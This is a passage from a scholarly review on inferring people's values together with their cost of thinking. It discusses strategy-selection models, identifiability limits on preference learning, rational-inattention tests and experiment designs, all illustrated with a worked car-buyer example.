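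Their data came from 280 people who chose among frozen orange juices up to 16 times each, for a total of 3,942 choices. A model with three states fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. In one state, people used most of the information about the juices. In another, they relied mainly on brand and sweetness, and in the third, they used only a few combinations of brand and attribute. As the total complexity of their earlier choices grew, people became more likely to rely on brand and sweetness.

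At the start of the task, the probability of using the most information rose with entropy up to about 0.6, then fell. A cost-benefit account could explain this. There is no need to think hard when one juice is obviously better, and a mistake matters little when all the juices are about equally good.

But the model doesn't contain the cost-benefit comparison itself. Swait and Adamowicz calculated entropy with equal weights on all the attributes, so a person's tastes affect their choice within a state but not which state the model puts them in. The model also has no thinking cost for the learner to recover.

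It also produces three sets of tastes. Swait and Adamowicz describe their approach as keeping a "compensatory framework", which represents a shortcut as a set of weights with zeros for the ignored attributes. For the car buyer, one state would have weights of 1, 0 and 0 and another would have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model would give no way to tell whether either set is what the buyer values. In the joint model, a single set of weights underlies both strategies.

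Even a weight near zero doesn't prove that people ignored an attribute. The model fits one set of tastes to everybody in the same state, so if half of them like sweetened juice and half dislike it, the estimated weight on sweetness could be close to zero although they all care about it.

Later choice models let complexity affect choices in more ways. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* reports that complexity and the time a person takes affect their strategy, their estimated utilities and the amount of error. It introduces a model that adjusts for all of these effects, which should improve predictions. But if the estimated utilities change with the number of options on the screen, they probably include some of the cost of thinking. The theory in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior* is closer to the joint model, since it includes a consumer's effort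 and their ability to choose.

### Inferring goals from limited planning

AI researchers have worked more directly on inferring both what someone wants and the limits on their thinking. In Evans and colleagues' model, the learner estimates an agent's utilities, its beliefs, how steeply it discounts the future and how noisy its choices are. It also estimates whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees its own temptation. The learner starts with uniform priors and adds up the probabilities over a grid, as in the table for the car buyer.

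Their agents show the same dependence between two estimates. When an agent takes a long route to the vegetarian café to avoid the doughnut shop, the model explains the detour best if the café's value and the strength of the discounting are in balance. If the café were worth far more, the agent could have walked past the doughnuts safely, and if it were worth little, the agent would have gone straight for a doughnut. When the learner also allows for false beliefs, the detour could also be explained by the agent heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

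The discounting in this model is a fixed trait, though. The car buyer thinks harder at k = 3 than at k = 1, but this agent doesn't discount less when more is at stake. The agent's values therefore affect how it acts under a given bias but not how biased it is.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled the limits on planning itself. In each search for a plan, their agent examines a randomly drawn number of situations, which averaged about 38 in the main experiments. It then carries out the partial plan it has found and plans again. In one game, the agent has to pick up keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. A short-sighted agent may use its only key on the first door and get stuck, but the learner can still infer which gem it wanted.

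After three quarters of the agent's moves, this method ranked the right gem first in 74 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent, no better than chance, for a standard method that assumes the agent acts optimally with some noise. Most of that gap arose because the standard method couldn't finish its calculations for a game this large. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it the situations the agent would visit in advance, its accuracy rose to 80 percent. Better evidence for the planning model comes from people who watched ten such games and guessed the goal. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with the standard method's, although only eight people took part.

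The method also worked on human players in a pilot with five people. It identified the right goal 79 percent of the time in the key games and 73 percent of the time in a word-building game with five possible goals. But the goals come from a short list, and the agent is assumed to want only one of them, so the learner never has to infer how much of one good a person would trade for another. The search budget also doesn't depend on how much the goal is worth.

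In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) had the learner infer each agent's budget. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes for the blue star when finding the way to the orange one takes a harder search, even though the orange star is no further away than before. A softmax rule can't explain this change because it depends only on the value of each action, not on how hard that value is to work out.

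Their formula is again a sum, this time over budgets b:

P(action) = Σ P(b | agent) × P(action | rewards, b).

Running the agent's planning procedure separately for every possible budget could take a very long time. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which can stop after any step and return the best answer so far. Because each step builds on the last, a single run to the largest budget also produces the answers for all smaller budgets. For budgets from 1 to 20, one run takes 20 steps, while separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

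The car buyer's choice works the same way if they consider the attributes in order and can stop after any of them. Car A is ahead after safety and B is ahead from comfort onwards, so the learner can work out from one pass that a buyer with a budget of one attribute would choose A and a buyer with a budget of two or three would choose B. Using a single pass saves little computation with two cars, but it makes the sum possible in a maze or a chess game.

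Jacob and colleagues tested whether the learner could recover the truth by simulating agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward.

| Model of the agents | Next actions predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed budget of 0 | 5% |
| Fixed budget of 20 | 16% |
| Noisy optimality | 20% |
| Inferred budget | 44% |

The learner recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues take this to suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. This is probably slightly too strong, since the simulated agents chose their actions partly at random, and even a learner with the right rewards would have mispredicted some of them. But the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to recover values, because the learner inferred how far the agents planned more accurately than it inferred their rewards, even though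 it had the correct model of how they planned.

The same paper also fits the model to human data. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the model identified the colour the speaker meant 84.0 percent of the time when it estimated a budget for each skill level, compared with 83.9 percent for noisy optimality. It did slightly worse than noisy optimality when it estimated a budget for each difficulty level, at 82.7 to 83.5 percent. In chess, it predicted 44.17 percent of moves, compared with 43.84 percent for the best competing model. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games, so they seem to reflect how much people think. The chess results can't show whether the method recovers people's values, because the analysis assumes that everybody wants to win.

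The model lets budgets vary from person to person but gives everyone the same rewards, which would be a serious problem with cars. If one buyer took A because they cared more about safety than other people do, the learner could attribute the choice only to a smaller budget. A budget also differs from a thinking cost, because it records that someone stopped after one attribute but not how high the stakes would have to be for them to go on.

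### Recent work and what is missing

Most preference inference still leaves out the cost of thinking. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields usually assume that people maximise their expected reward. This assumption can work very well. Rawat and Rust cite a model of route preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips and that improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

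Leaving out thinking costs is riskier when the aim is to predict what people would do in a new situation. In Rawat and Rust's example, economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under a high tax on new cars and used them to predict the effect of lowering the tax. If some drivers had been using mental shortcuts when choosing a car, a large price change could also alter how carefully they choose, and a model with fixed preferences and random errors would not account for that.

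Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, inferred a limit on memory in simulated users. The users look at an object in one room of a maze and then have to walk to the matching exit, but may forget the object on the way. A user with a poor memory goes back to check. From 100 steps of behaviour, the learner estimated the rate of forgetting, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.0087. Before it reached its final estimate, rates of 0.4 and 0.6 sometimes appeared about equally plausible because they led to similar behaviour. The learner was also given the users' goal. Without that information, it could have attributed the trips back to a preference for the room.

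The closest recent model to the one in the car example comes from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). Language models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. The learner estimates how much each of these matters to the player. At the same time, it estimates the probability ω that the player looks only one step ahead instead of planning to the end of the game, along with discounting, random lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. Like the joint model, this model combines trade-offs between several values with a mixture of careful and careless ways of choosing.

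Abels and colleagues found that estimating everything together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in the others with some success, whereas preferences measured by standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently. This is encouraging, because a real value should carry over from one situation to another. But ω is a single number that doesn't change with the stakes, so fitting it shows how often a player takes the shortcut but not what would make them stop.

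Ho and Griffiths named "inverse resource rationality" as a direction for research in 2021. They mostly meant studying how people allow for each other's limited thinking, for example by considering how long someone took to decide. They also warned that progress would depend on better forward models. A brief search found no study that recovers people's utilities by inverting a full strategy-selection model, although one may well exist.

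Mohnert and colleagues' experiment with gambles would be a natural place to try joint inference. Their model already considers effort when selecting strategies, but it equates the value of a gamble with its payoff in money. The model could instead estimate each person's weight on losses together with the weight on effort. This would also make for a fairer comparison with cumulative prospect theory, which predicted their data better but was allowed to fit people's attitudes to losses.

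## When choices can tell costs from values, and when they cannot

Joint inference always gives an answer, but observing more choices won't necessarily lead the learner to the right one. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value, and some quantities in the car example are not identifiable.

### What the two cars can't reveal

Suppose the buyer scored every attribute out of 100 instead of ten. WADD's average gain would be 8 instead of 0.8, and a second of thinking would cost 1 instead of 0.1. With β at 0.2 instead of 2, the selection rule would give the same probabilities as before:

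0.2 × (8k − 1 × 14) = 2 × (0.8k − 0.1 × 14).

Multiplying the utilities and λ by any positive number and dividing β by the same number changes no prediction, so the learner can at best infer the ratios among the utilities and λ. For this buyer, each second of thinking lowers utility by 0.1 and each point of safety (out of ten) raises it by 0.5, so they would think for up to five seconds to gain one point of safety. Rescaling does not change this rate of exchange.

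Ratios are enough for recommending a car, but not for comparing people. One buyer might care half as much about cars as the person in the example, so that G = 0.4, with λ = 0.1 and β = 2. Another might care as much as that person but dislike thinking twice as much, with G = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and β = 1. Both switch at k = 3.5 and take car B with the same probability at every level of stakes, so the learner can't tell whether someone dislikes thinking or just isn't very interested in cars.

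For a person with the usual weights but a thinking cost of λ = 0.5, WADD's extra 14 seconds carry a penalty of 7.0, so they switch to WADD only at k = 7.0/0.8 = 8.75. They use it about four times in a million at k = 1 and about once in 10,000 at k = 3. Someone with a strict priority for safety would probably choose car B by accident more often than that. A learner with data only from k = 1 and k = 3 can't tell these two people apart, however many choices the data include. At k = 10 it could, because the person with the high thinking cost would choose car B 88 percent of the time.

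Raising the stakes can refute a strict priority but can't prove one, because a high enough λ can always explain another choice of car A, though less plausibly as the stakes rise. If the buyer still takes A at k = 100, that explanation requires a λ above about 5.7, which means giving up more than 11 points of safety on a ten-point scale to save one second of thought. A learner that then infers a strict priority is relying on a prior belief that nobody's λ is that high.

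Even unlimited choices between cars A and B at every level of stakes would leave the weights uncertain. Compare the usual buyer with one who has a weight of 0.75 on safety, λ = 0.025 and β = 8. For the second buyer G is 0.2, and

8 × (0.2k − 0.025 × 14) = 2 × (0.8k − 0.1 × 14),

so the two behave identically with these cars. The table of joint estimates could favour a weight of 0.5 only because the learner had fixed β at 2. To separate these buyers, the learner needs a different pair of cars, for instance one where the safer car leads by one point on safety and trails by two on both comfort and price. At stakes high enough for both buyers to use WADD, the first takes the less safe car and the second takes the safer one.

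Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, borrow names for two such problems from Amin and Singh. Differences of scale are "representational" and harmless, since rescaling a person's values doesn't change their preferences. "Experimental" problems go away once the learner has seen optimal behaviour in enough different environments, much as the learner can identify the high-cost buyer at k = 10. Armstrong and Mindermann study a worse problem, which can remain however many environments the learner observes.

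### Why any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which is what the person does in each situation. All of the person's shortcuts, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. The learner must infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has the complete policy, so observing the person further would add no information.

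Their first result is that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. A buyer who chooses A at low stakes and B at high stakes might love safety, hate it or care only about the colour of the seats. A planner that always makes these choices fits all three cases. Without an assumption about the planner, we cannot rule out any values from behaviour. Rawat and Rust count the milder problem, that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, among the foundational challenges that econometrics shares with inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that infers rewards from behaviour.

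A learner that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best policy for the true reward function. They take over a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, according to which every policy π has some reward function R that makes it at least half as bad as the worst case:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

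With two cars whose values can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the worst possible recommendation loses 2. A learner that knows nothing about the buyer's values can toss a coin, which loses 1 on average when one car is worth 1 and the other −1. No other method has a smaller average loss in the worst case.

These results are not surprising, since they assume nothing about how people plan. In other fields, researchers usually escape this kind of result by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they construct three degenerate explanations that fit any policy:

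- Nothing has any value, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- Doing exactly what the person does has a value of 1, anything else has a value of 0, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate value.
- Doing exactly what the person does has a value of −1, anything else has a value of 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate value.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that policy, and this takes very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three degenerate explanations consists of that description and a few more lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation would have to be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong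 and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments, such as that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing the sign of the true reward function and making the planner seek the worst instead of the best takes hardly any code, so simplicity can't distinguish a buyer who wants a safe car from one who wants a dangerous car and is systematically bad at getting it.

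Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions, which nobody could have learned from observation alone.

They also consider resource rationality. In theory, it could show that many biases are the best use of limited computation in some range of environments, perhaps those of our ancestors, and this would supply priors on how people plan. They doubt that this will work, because it seems extremely difficult in practice and because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. The objection about goals applies to models in which evolution selected the strategies. It has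 less force against Lieder and Griffiths' model, where people learn from their own payoffs which strategies are worth using. The objection about difficulty still applies to that model, and it is supported by the trouble researchers have had listing strategies and deciding how heavily to weigh effort.

### What the cost-benefit assumption rules out

If the buyer chooses strategies by trading accuracy against cost, the learner doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. The selection rule from the car example rules out all three degenerate explanations, though for different reasons, and two of them can become possible again if the learner doesn't constrain the cost function.

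| Degenerate explanation | With the selection rule of the example | With any cost function that is the same at all stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has any value | Excluded, because higher stakes would make no difference | Survives if thinking costs nothing and ties can go either way |
| The person values doing exactly what they do | Excluded, but only because the weights must be the same at all stakes | Survives if values can change with the stakes |
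| The person has the opposite values and seeks the worst | Excluded, because β must be positive | Excluded, because the person must choose the best option given what they know |

If nothing matters to the buyer, G is zero, so P(WADD) is the same at every level of stakes k and can't rise as it does in the example. But this depends on the softmax rule, which splits ties evenly. Under strict cost-benefit reasoning, someone who neither gains nor loses by thinking could use LEX at k = 1 and WADD at k = 3 without making a mistake.

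The cost-benefit assumption does not rule out a buyer who values taking A at k = 1 and B at k = 3 for their own sake. This buyer gets what they want every time without needing to think. The learner can reject this explanation only by making an assumption about values rather than thinking. The assumption is that the buyer values safety, comfort and price, and gives them the same weights for Monday's cheap rental as for the car they will keep for ten years.

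The cost-benefit assumption, that people tend to pick the strategy worth more to them, is most useful for ruling out reversed values. Without it, reversing the signs of the utilities, λ and β together would leave every prediction unchanged, just as rescaling them does. The assumption requires β to be positive, which excludes the reversed buyer.

None of this works if the cost can be any number for any way of choosing in any situation. The learner could then explain whatever the buyer did by assigning it zero cost and everything else a very high cost, and any reward function would fit again. This explanation would be equivalent to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's first result. **Assuming that people trade accuracy against cost helps only if the learner also restricts the cost**, for example to a fixed amount per second.

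The learner also cannot discover from the buyer's choices whether the assumption is true, because the degenerate explanations fit those choices as well as the resource-rational one does. Laboratory evidence supports the assumption, but in experiments like Krueger and colleagues', the experimenters set the payoffs and assumed that participants wanted points or money. Their assumption seems reasonable to me, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is harder to justify for safety and comfort than for money.

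### Testing for costly attention when the payoffs are known

Economists have worked out how much a learner can infer if it makes general assumptions about the cost without specifying a formula or a list of strategies. They mostly study rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against its cost to decide how much to take in. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test that a pattern of mistakes passes if and only if it is consistent with a general model of this kind. They also showed how much choices can reveal about the cost of information.

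The test requires more than a list of choices. The analyst needs to know the possible situations, how likely each one is, and the utility of each action in each situation. The analyst also needs to know how often the person takes each action in each situation, in at least two environments where the utilities differ. The person's prior beliefs and cost of information must be the same in every environment. The utilities are known in advance, and the test recovers only the costs.

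According to *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2023), the test's first condition, "no improving action switches", ensures that the person chooses the best action given the information they have gathered. The second, "no improving attention cycles", ensures that some cost function can explain how they divide their attention between problems. If the person could do better overall by swapping the attention they give to different problems, no cost function can explain their behaviour, because a swap leaves the total cost of attention unchanged.

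In the car buyer's usual mix of choices, the safer car is worse by 2.0 on average in two cases out of five. We assume that it is better by 2.0 on average in the other three. A buyer who looked only at safety would be right to take the safer car, so the first condition holds. The next table gives the average gain over always taking the safer car.

| Stakes (k) | P(WADD) | Gain with the buyer's own attention | Gain with the attention from the other row |
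| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.185 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.114 | 0.556 |

The second condition also holds, because the buyer's own attention yields 2.299 in total and swapping it would yield 1.261. The condition would fail if the buyer thought less carefully when more was at stake, as someone who panics might.

The same figures put bounds on the cost of attention. At k = 1, the buyer could have gained another 0.52 by attending as closely as at k = 3. They didn't, so the extra attention must cost at least 0.52. At k = 3 they did attend that closely, and the extra attention gained them 1.558, so it costs at most 1.558. It amounts to using WADD in 65 percent more of their choices, or 9.1 more seconds per choice on average. That puts λ between 0.057 and 0.171 (the true value is 0.1).

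The learner didn't need β to get these bounds, and it needed the list of strategies only to express the cost per second. But it did need G. If the buyer's weight on safety were 0.75, the bounds on λ would be a quarter as high, at 0.014 and 0.043. Caplin and Dean's test can therefore bound costs only when the person's values are already known.

### When both utilities and costs are unknown

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses the same two conditions to infer utilities as well. He is mainly interested in radars that adapt to their surroundings, but the mathematics is the same for people. The analyst observes unlimited trials in at least two environments, seeing the true situation and the action each time but not the agent's information. As in Caplin and Dean's test, only the payoffs can differ between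 environments. Some combination of utilities and costs explains the data if and only if a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

The method returns every combination that satisfies the inequalities, not a single best estimate, and all of them explain the data equally well. This set can be very large. With two situations, two cars and two levels of stakes, the method has ten unknowns and only six inequalities. With a single environment, any information cost would satisfy the inequalities.

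According to Krishnamurthy, an analyst who knows either the utilities or the cost can reconstruct the other. If the analyst knows neither, the test "loses specificity" because arbitrary choices of the two can satisfy the inequalities. For example, constant utility and zero cost always satisfy them, but this describes a degenerate case in which nothing matters to the buyer.

To fix this, Krishnamurthy requires every inequality to hold by at least some margin ε. This excludes constant utility, where the two sides are equal, but little else. Any combination of utilities and costs that satisfies the inequalities strictly will also satisfy them by ε once the analyst multiplies both by a large enough number, so weights of 0.5 and 0.75 would both still be allowed.

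Krishnamurthy has another, more encouraging result, about an agent that collects observations one at a time until it is ready to decide between two hypotheses. The analyst knows how long the agent takes on average in each environment and sets the cost of each observation to 1, which only fixes the scale. The average time then gives the average cost of observing, so the analyst can infer a range for how much each kind of mistake costs the agent.

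For the car buyer, the extra 9.1 seconds at k = 3 play the same role. If a second costs 1, the bounds from the two levels of stakes imply that WADD's average gain is worth between 4.7 and 14 seconds of thinking (the true figure is 0.8/0.1 = 8 seconds). The learner has inferred a value from a cost, but that value is only the average gain, which can be the same for buyers with different weights. The learner also has to assume that the buyer's thinking cost is proportional to time.

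When both the cost and the values are unknown, a learner that ignores the cost can exclude the true values, even if it returns every set of values that makes the behaviour optimal. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) show this in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*. In their example, a captain can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. Dangerous waters carry a penalty of 100. The best route leads to port A, but the captain is under a heavy mental burden and knows that they are prone to mistakes, so they take a more forgiving route to port B. A learner that assumes flawless planning would expect anyone with these values to sail to port A, so it rejects the captain's true values even if it knows exactly how the captain behaves.

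The car example's initial bound of 7/8 on the weight for safety failed for the same reason. Çelikok and colleagues define a larger set that contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour, but the learner must know the form of the captain's planning cost to use it. *Attentional Complements* describes a similar error in markets, where costly attention can make substitutes look like complements. A company that ignored the cost of attention might wrongly conclude that customers want to buy both goods.

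### Choices between menus and decisions to stop thinking

A learner can also look at which choices people prefer to face. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, imagine that a coin toss will send you to a seafood or a steak restaurant. You could choose a dish for each restaurant beforehand, or wait for the coin toss before choosing. If thinking about your tastes is costly, you would rather wait, because otherwise you might compare tuna with salmon and then be sent to the steak restaurant.

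Suppose the coin sends the car buyer to one of two dealers at k = 3, and the buyer always uses the strategy with the higher value of computation. If they wait for the toss, they use WADD, because it gains 2.4 on average and costs only 1.4 more than LEX. They end up 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7 ahead of where they would be if they took the safer car without thinking. If they have to choose a car at both dealers before the toss, each choice has only a half chance of counting. WADD's gain falls to 1.2 per choice, so they use LEX twice and end up 0.6 behind. They would therefore give up as much as 1.3 to have the coin tossed first. A buyer with a strict priority and the same λ would use LEX in both cases and give up only 0.3. The two buyers may take the same car at k = 1, but they differ in how much they would give up to avoid choosing in advance.

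Ergin and Sarver's model gives each menu of options a value:

value of a menu = max over ways of thinking of (expected utility of the option chosen − cost of thinking).

The model uses a person's preferences between menus of lotteries, but not what they later choose from the menu. Ergin and Sarver prove that preferences have this form if they satisfy five axioms. The person can rank all menus consistently, and small changes in a menu don't cause jumps in its value. Extra options never make a menu worse, which excludes people who prefer smaller menus because they fear temptation or regret. The person also never prefers planning for two menus to facing the better one. Finally, if part of a plan has a fixed outcome, changing that outcome doesn't affect how the person ranks menus for the rest of the plan.

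Utilities are not known in advance in this model. The learner recovers both the tastes a person might discover by thinking and the cost of thinking, and both are unique in a suitably reduced form. This is the strongest positive result for the learner's purpose, but it has a limitation similar to the problem of scale. The model combines how likely a taste is with how strong it is, so a 10 percent chance of caring a lot about comfort is equivalent to a 20 percent chance of caring half as much.

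The data are also hard to get. The learner would have to ask the car buyer to rank menus of gambles over cars, because in an earlier model by Ergin, preferences over menus of ordinary options did not uniquely determine tastes and costs. The uniqueness theorem assumes a complete ranking of all menus of gambles, though a few well-chosen questions might still help narrow the range of λ. The model also concerns someone who is unsure of their own tastes, whereas the buyer in the example knows their weights and only has to do the arithmetic.

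In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) examine when it makes sense to describe thinking in terms of costs and benefits at all. They identify the properties a person's reasoning must have for this description to fit their decision to stop thinking. In the working paper of the same title, Penta and Alaoui call these properties weak and intuitive, and conclude that the description is justified for a large class of problems.

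This is reassuring about the selection rule, but many kinds of people satisfy such a weak condition. Observing whether someone keeps thinking or stops yields a value of further reasoning to set against its cost. That value need not be G, the gain in utility. A buyer might keep comparing cars because they enjoy it or are anxious about making a mistake, and their stopping decisions could still fit a cost-benefit description. To infer utility weights from those decisions, the learner has to assume that the buyer thinks in order to choose a better car.

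### Conditions for separating costs from values

In the car example, the learner can separate costs from values completely if they see the right choices. At k = 10 the usual buyer almost always uses WADD, so the learner can infer the weights as if thinking had no cost. Suppose the buyer takes a car that leads by two points on safety when it trails by one on both comfort and price, but not when it trails by three on both. Their weight on safety is then between 1/3 and 3/5, so G is between 0.56 and 1.2. Since they switch strategies at k = 1.75, λ is between 0.07 and 0.15. More pairs of cars would narrow both ranges, and the learner could infer β from how abruptly the buyer switches.

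For this to work, all of the following have to be true:

- The buyer tends to choose the strategy that is worth more to them after costs. The learner has to assume this, although a buyer who thought less as the stakes rose would be evidence against it.
- The buyer values the cars' attributes, with the same weights at every level of stakes. Only the known multiplier k changes.
- Each strategy costs the same at every level of stakes, or the learner knows by how much the cost changes.
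- The learner sees choices on both sides of the switch. If it only sees choices below the switch, it gets a lower bound on λ and can't exclude a strict priority.
- At high stakes, the buyer faces pairs of cars for which different weights lead to different choices. A learner that already knows the weights can do without this.
- The learner knows what kinds of choices the buyer is used to, because G depends on them.
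- Something fixes the scale, such as weights that sum to 1 or a cost of 1 per second. The learner should then report ratios and avoid comparing how much two people dislike thinking.

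## Choosing what to observe: stakes, effort, response times and information search

Few people choose between cars A and B twice, let alone once at k = 1 and again at k = 10. A learner who needs to observe both choices will usually have to arrange them, or else record how the buyer decides as well as which car they choose.

### Raising the stakes

Stakes sometimes vary without the learner's help, since the same person may rent a car for a weekend and later buy one. Which stakes are most useful depends on what the learner wants to know. Suppose it already knows G and β and sees 100 choices between A and B at one level of stakes. The standard error of its estimate of λ is then about

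1 / (14β × √(100 × P(WADD) × P(LEX))).

| Stakes (k) | P(WADD) | Standard error of λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.008 |
| 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.011 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 2.6 |

The true λ is 0.1, so a hundred choices at k = 10 provide almost no information about it, but they are the best choices for finding the weights. The learner therefore needs some choices near the switching point and others far above it.

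The learner doesn't know in advance how high the stakes must be for the buyer to change cars, but it can keep doubling them until that happens. Doubling the stakes from k = 1 to k = 2 raises the usual buyer's use of WADD from 23 to 60 percent. The person with λ = 0.5 still uses LEX almost every time at k = 2, and changes cars somewhere between k = 8 and k = 16.

This assumes that only the value of thinking changes with k. But someone who plans to keep a car for ten years may expect to drive children in it. If that raises their weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.9, they will take car A at every level of stakes, and the learner will infer a strict priority or a very high thinking cost.

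A learner can avoid this by varying the probability that the choice takes effect. Suppose a buyer choosing a car at k = 10 knows that their choice has a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. Careful thought is worth as much to them as it would be at k = 1, but the cars and how they will use them are the same. This method can only lower the stakes from those of a real purchase, and it assumes that the buyer gives the consequences a tenth of their usual weight, which people often don't do.

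Higher stakes may also make people work harder without making them choose better. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, and paid them nothing, an ordinary amount or a very large amount for correct answers. The very large payment lengthened response times by about 40 percent but improved the answers only slightly or not at all. If the car buyer responds this way, they will look longer at the safety scores and still take car A. The learner would observe no switch and overestimate λ, even though the buyer was willing to think for longer.

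### Lowering the effort

Instead of making accuracy worth more, the learner can make it cheaper. If WADD took no longer than LEX, the thinking cost would drop out of the selection rule:

P(WADD) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.8)) = 0.83 at k = 1.

This is true for any λ, so it also applies to the person with the high thinking cost. A single choice of car B would then favour the shortcut explanation over a strict priority with a 5 percent error rate by nearly 17 to 1, even without high stakes.

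Because λ drops out, such choices can't reveal how large it is. To estimate it, the learner has to reduce WADD's extra time gradually. At k = 1, the usual buyer is equally likely to use either strategy when WADD takes 0.8/0.1 = 8 seconds longer, and the high-cost person is equally likely to use either when it takes 1.6 seconds longer.

Nobody can do the whole calculation for the buyer without knowing their weights. A program could display weighted totals for both cars using the learner's guess at the weights, but if the buyer followed those totals, the learner would only recover its own guess. The program could instead ask the buyer to enter the weights, but then the totals would be only as accurate as the buyer's report. Without the weights, a display can do only the reading and comparing for the buyer, and perhaps subtract one car's scores from the other's.

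| What the display does | Extra time for WADD | P(WADD), λ = 0.1 | P(WADD), λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14 s | 0.23 | almost 0 |
| Makes reading and comparing free | 10 s | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| Also shows the difference on each attribute | 5 s | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Removes the time difference | 0 s | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Showing the differences on the screen still leaves the buyer with three multiplications and two additions. It helps the usual buyer a lot, but the high-cost person still nearly always takes the shortcut.

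To reach the last row, the learner could slow the shortcut down by having the screen accept no answer for the first 20 seconds, so that LEX saves no time. This needs no weights, but it works only if the buyer avoids thinking because it takes time. Someone who dislikes the arithmetic itself will still look at safety and wait out the remaining seconds. Comparing the two interventions would help to show whether the buyer is avoiding the time or the arithmetic, since one who starts taking car B under the forced wait was probably saving time.

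A new display can also change what people notice. A list of differences makes car B's seven-point leads on comfort and price very noticeable. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices* describes three studies that varied the complexity of gambles through their probabilities, payoffs and number of outcomes. Complexity affected response times, consistency, how much risk people took and how heavily they weighted rare outcomes. So if the buyer changes cars when the display becomes simpler, the learner still has to determine whether the new display removed an obstacle or drew attention to something the buyer cares little about.

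### Keeping the effort and removing the preference

Another kind of experiment keeps the difficulty of a choice but removes the preference that is supposed to explain what people choose. If they still choose the same way, that preference probably wasn't the reason. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried this with attitudes to risk. People tend to overvalue a small chance of a gain and undervalue a large one, and do the reverse with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. Many people also show loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains. Prospect theory accounts for both.

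Oprea's participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as one with $25 in each of 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. When the set was a lottery, it paid the contents of one box drawn at random. When it was a "deterministic mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. Valuing the mirror takes much the same reading and arithmetic as valuing the lottery, but the mirror carries no risk, so any value other than $22.50 is a mistake. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, mostly by choosing between the set and sure amounts that rose in one-dollar steps.

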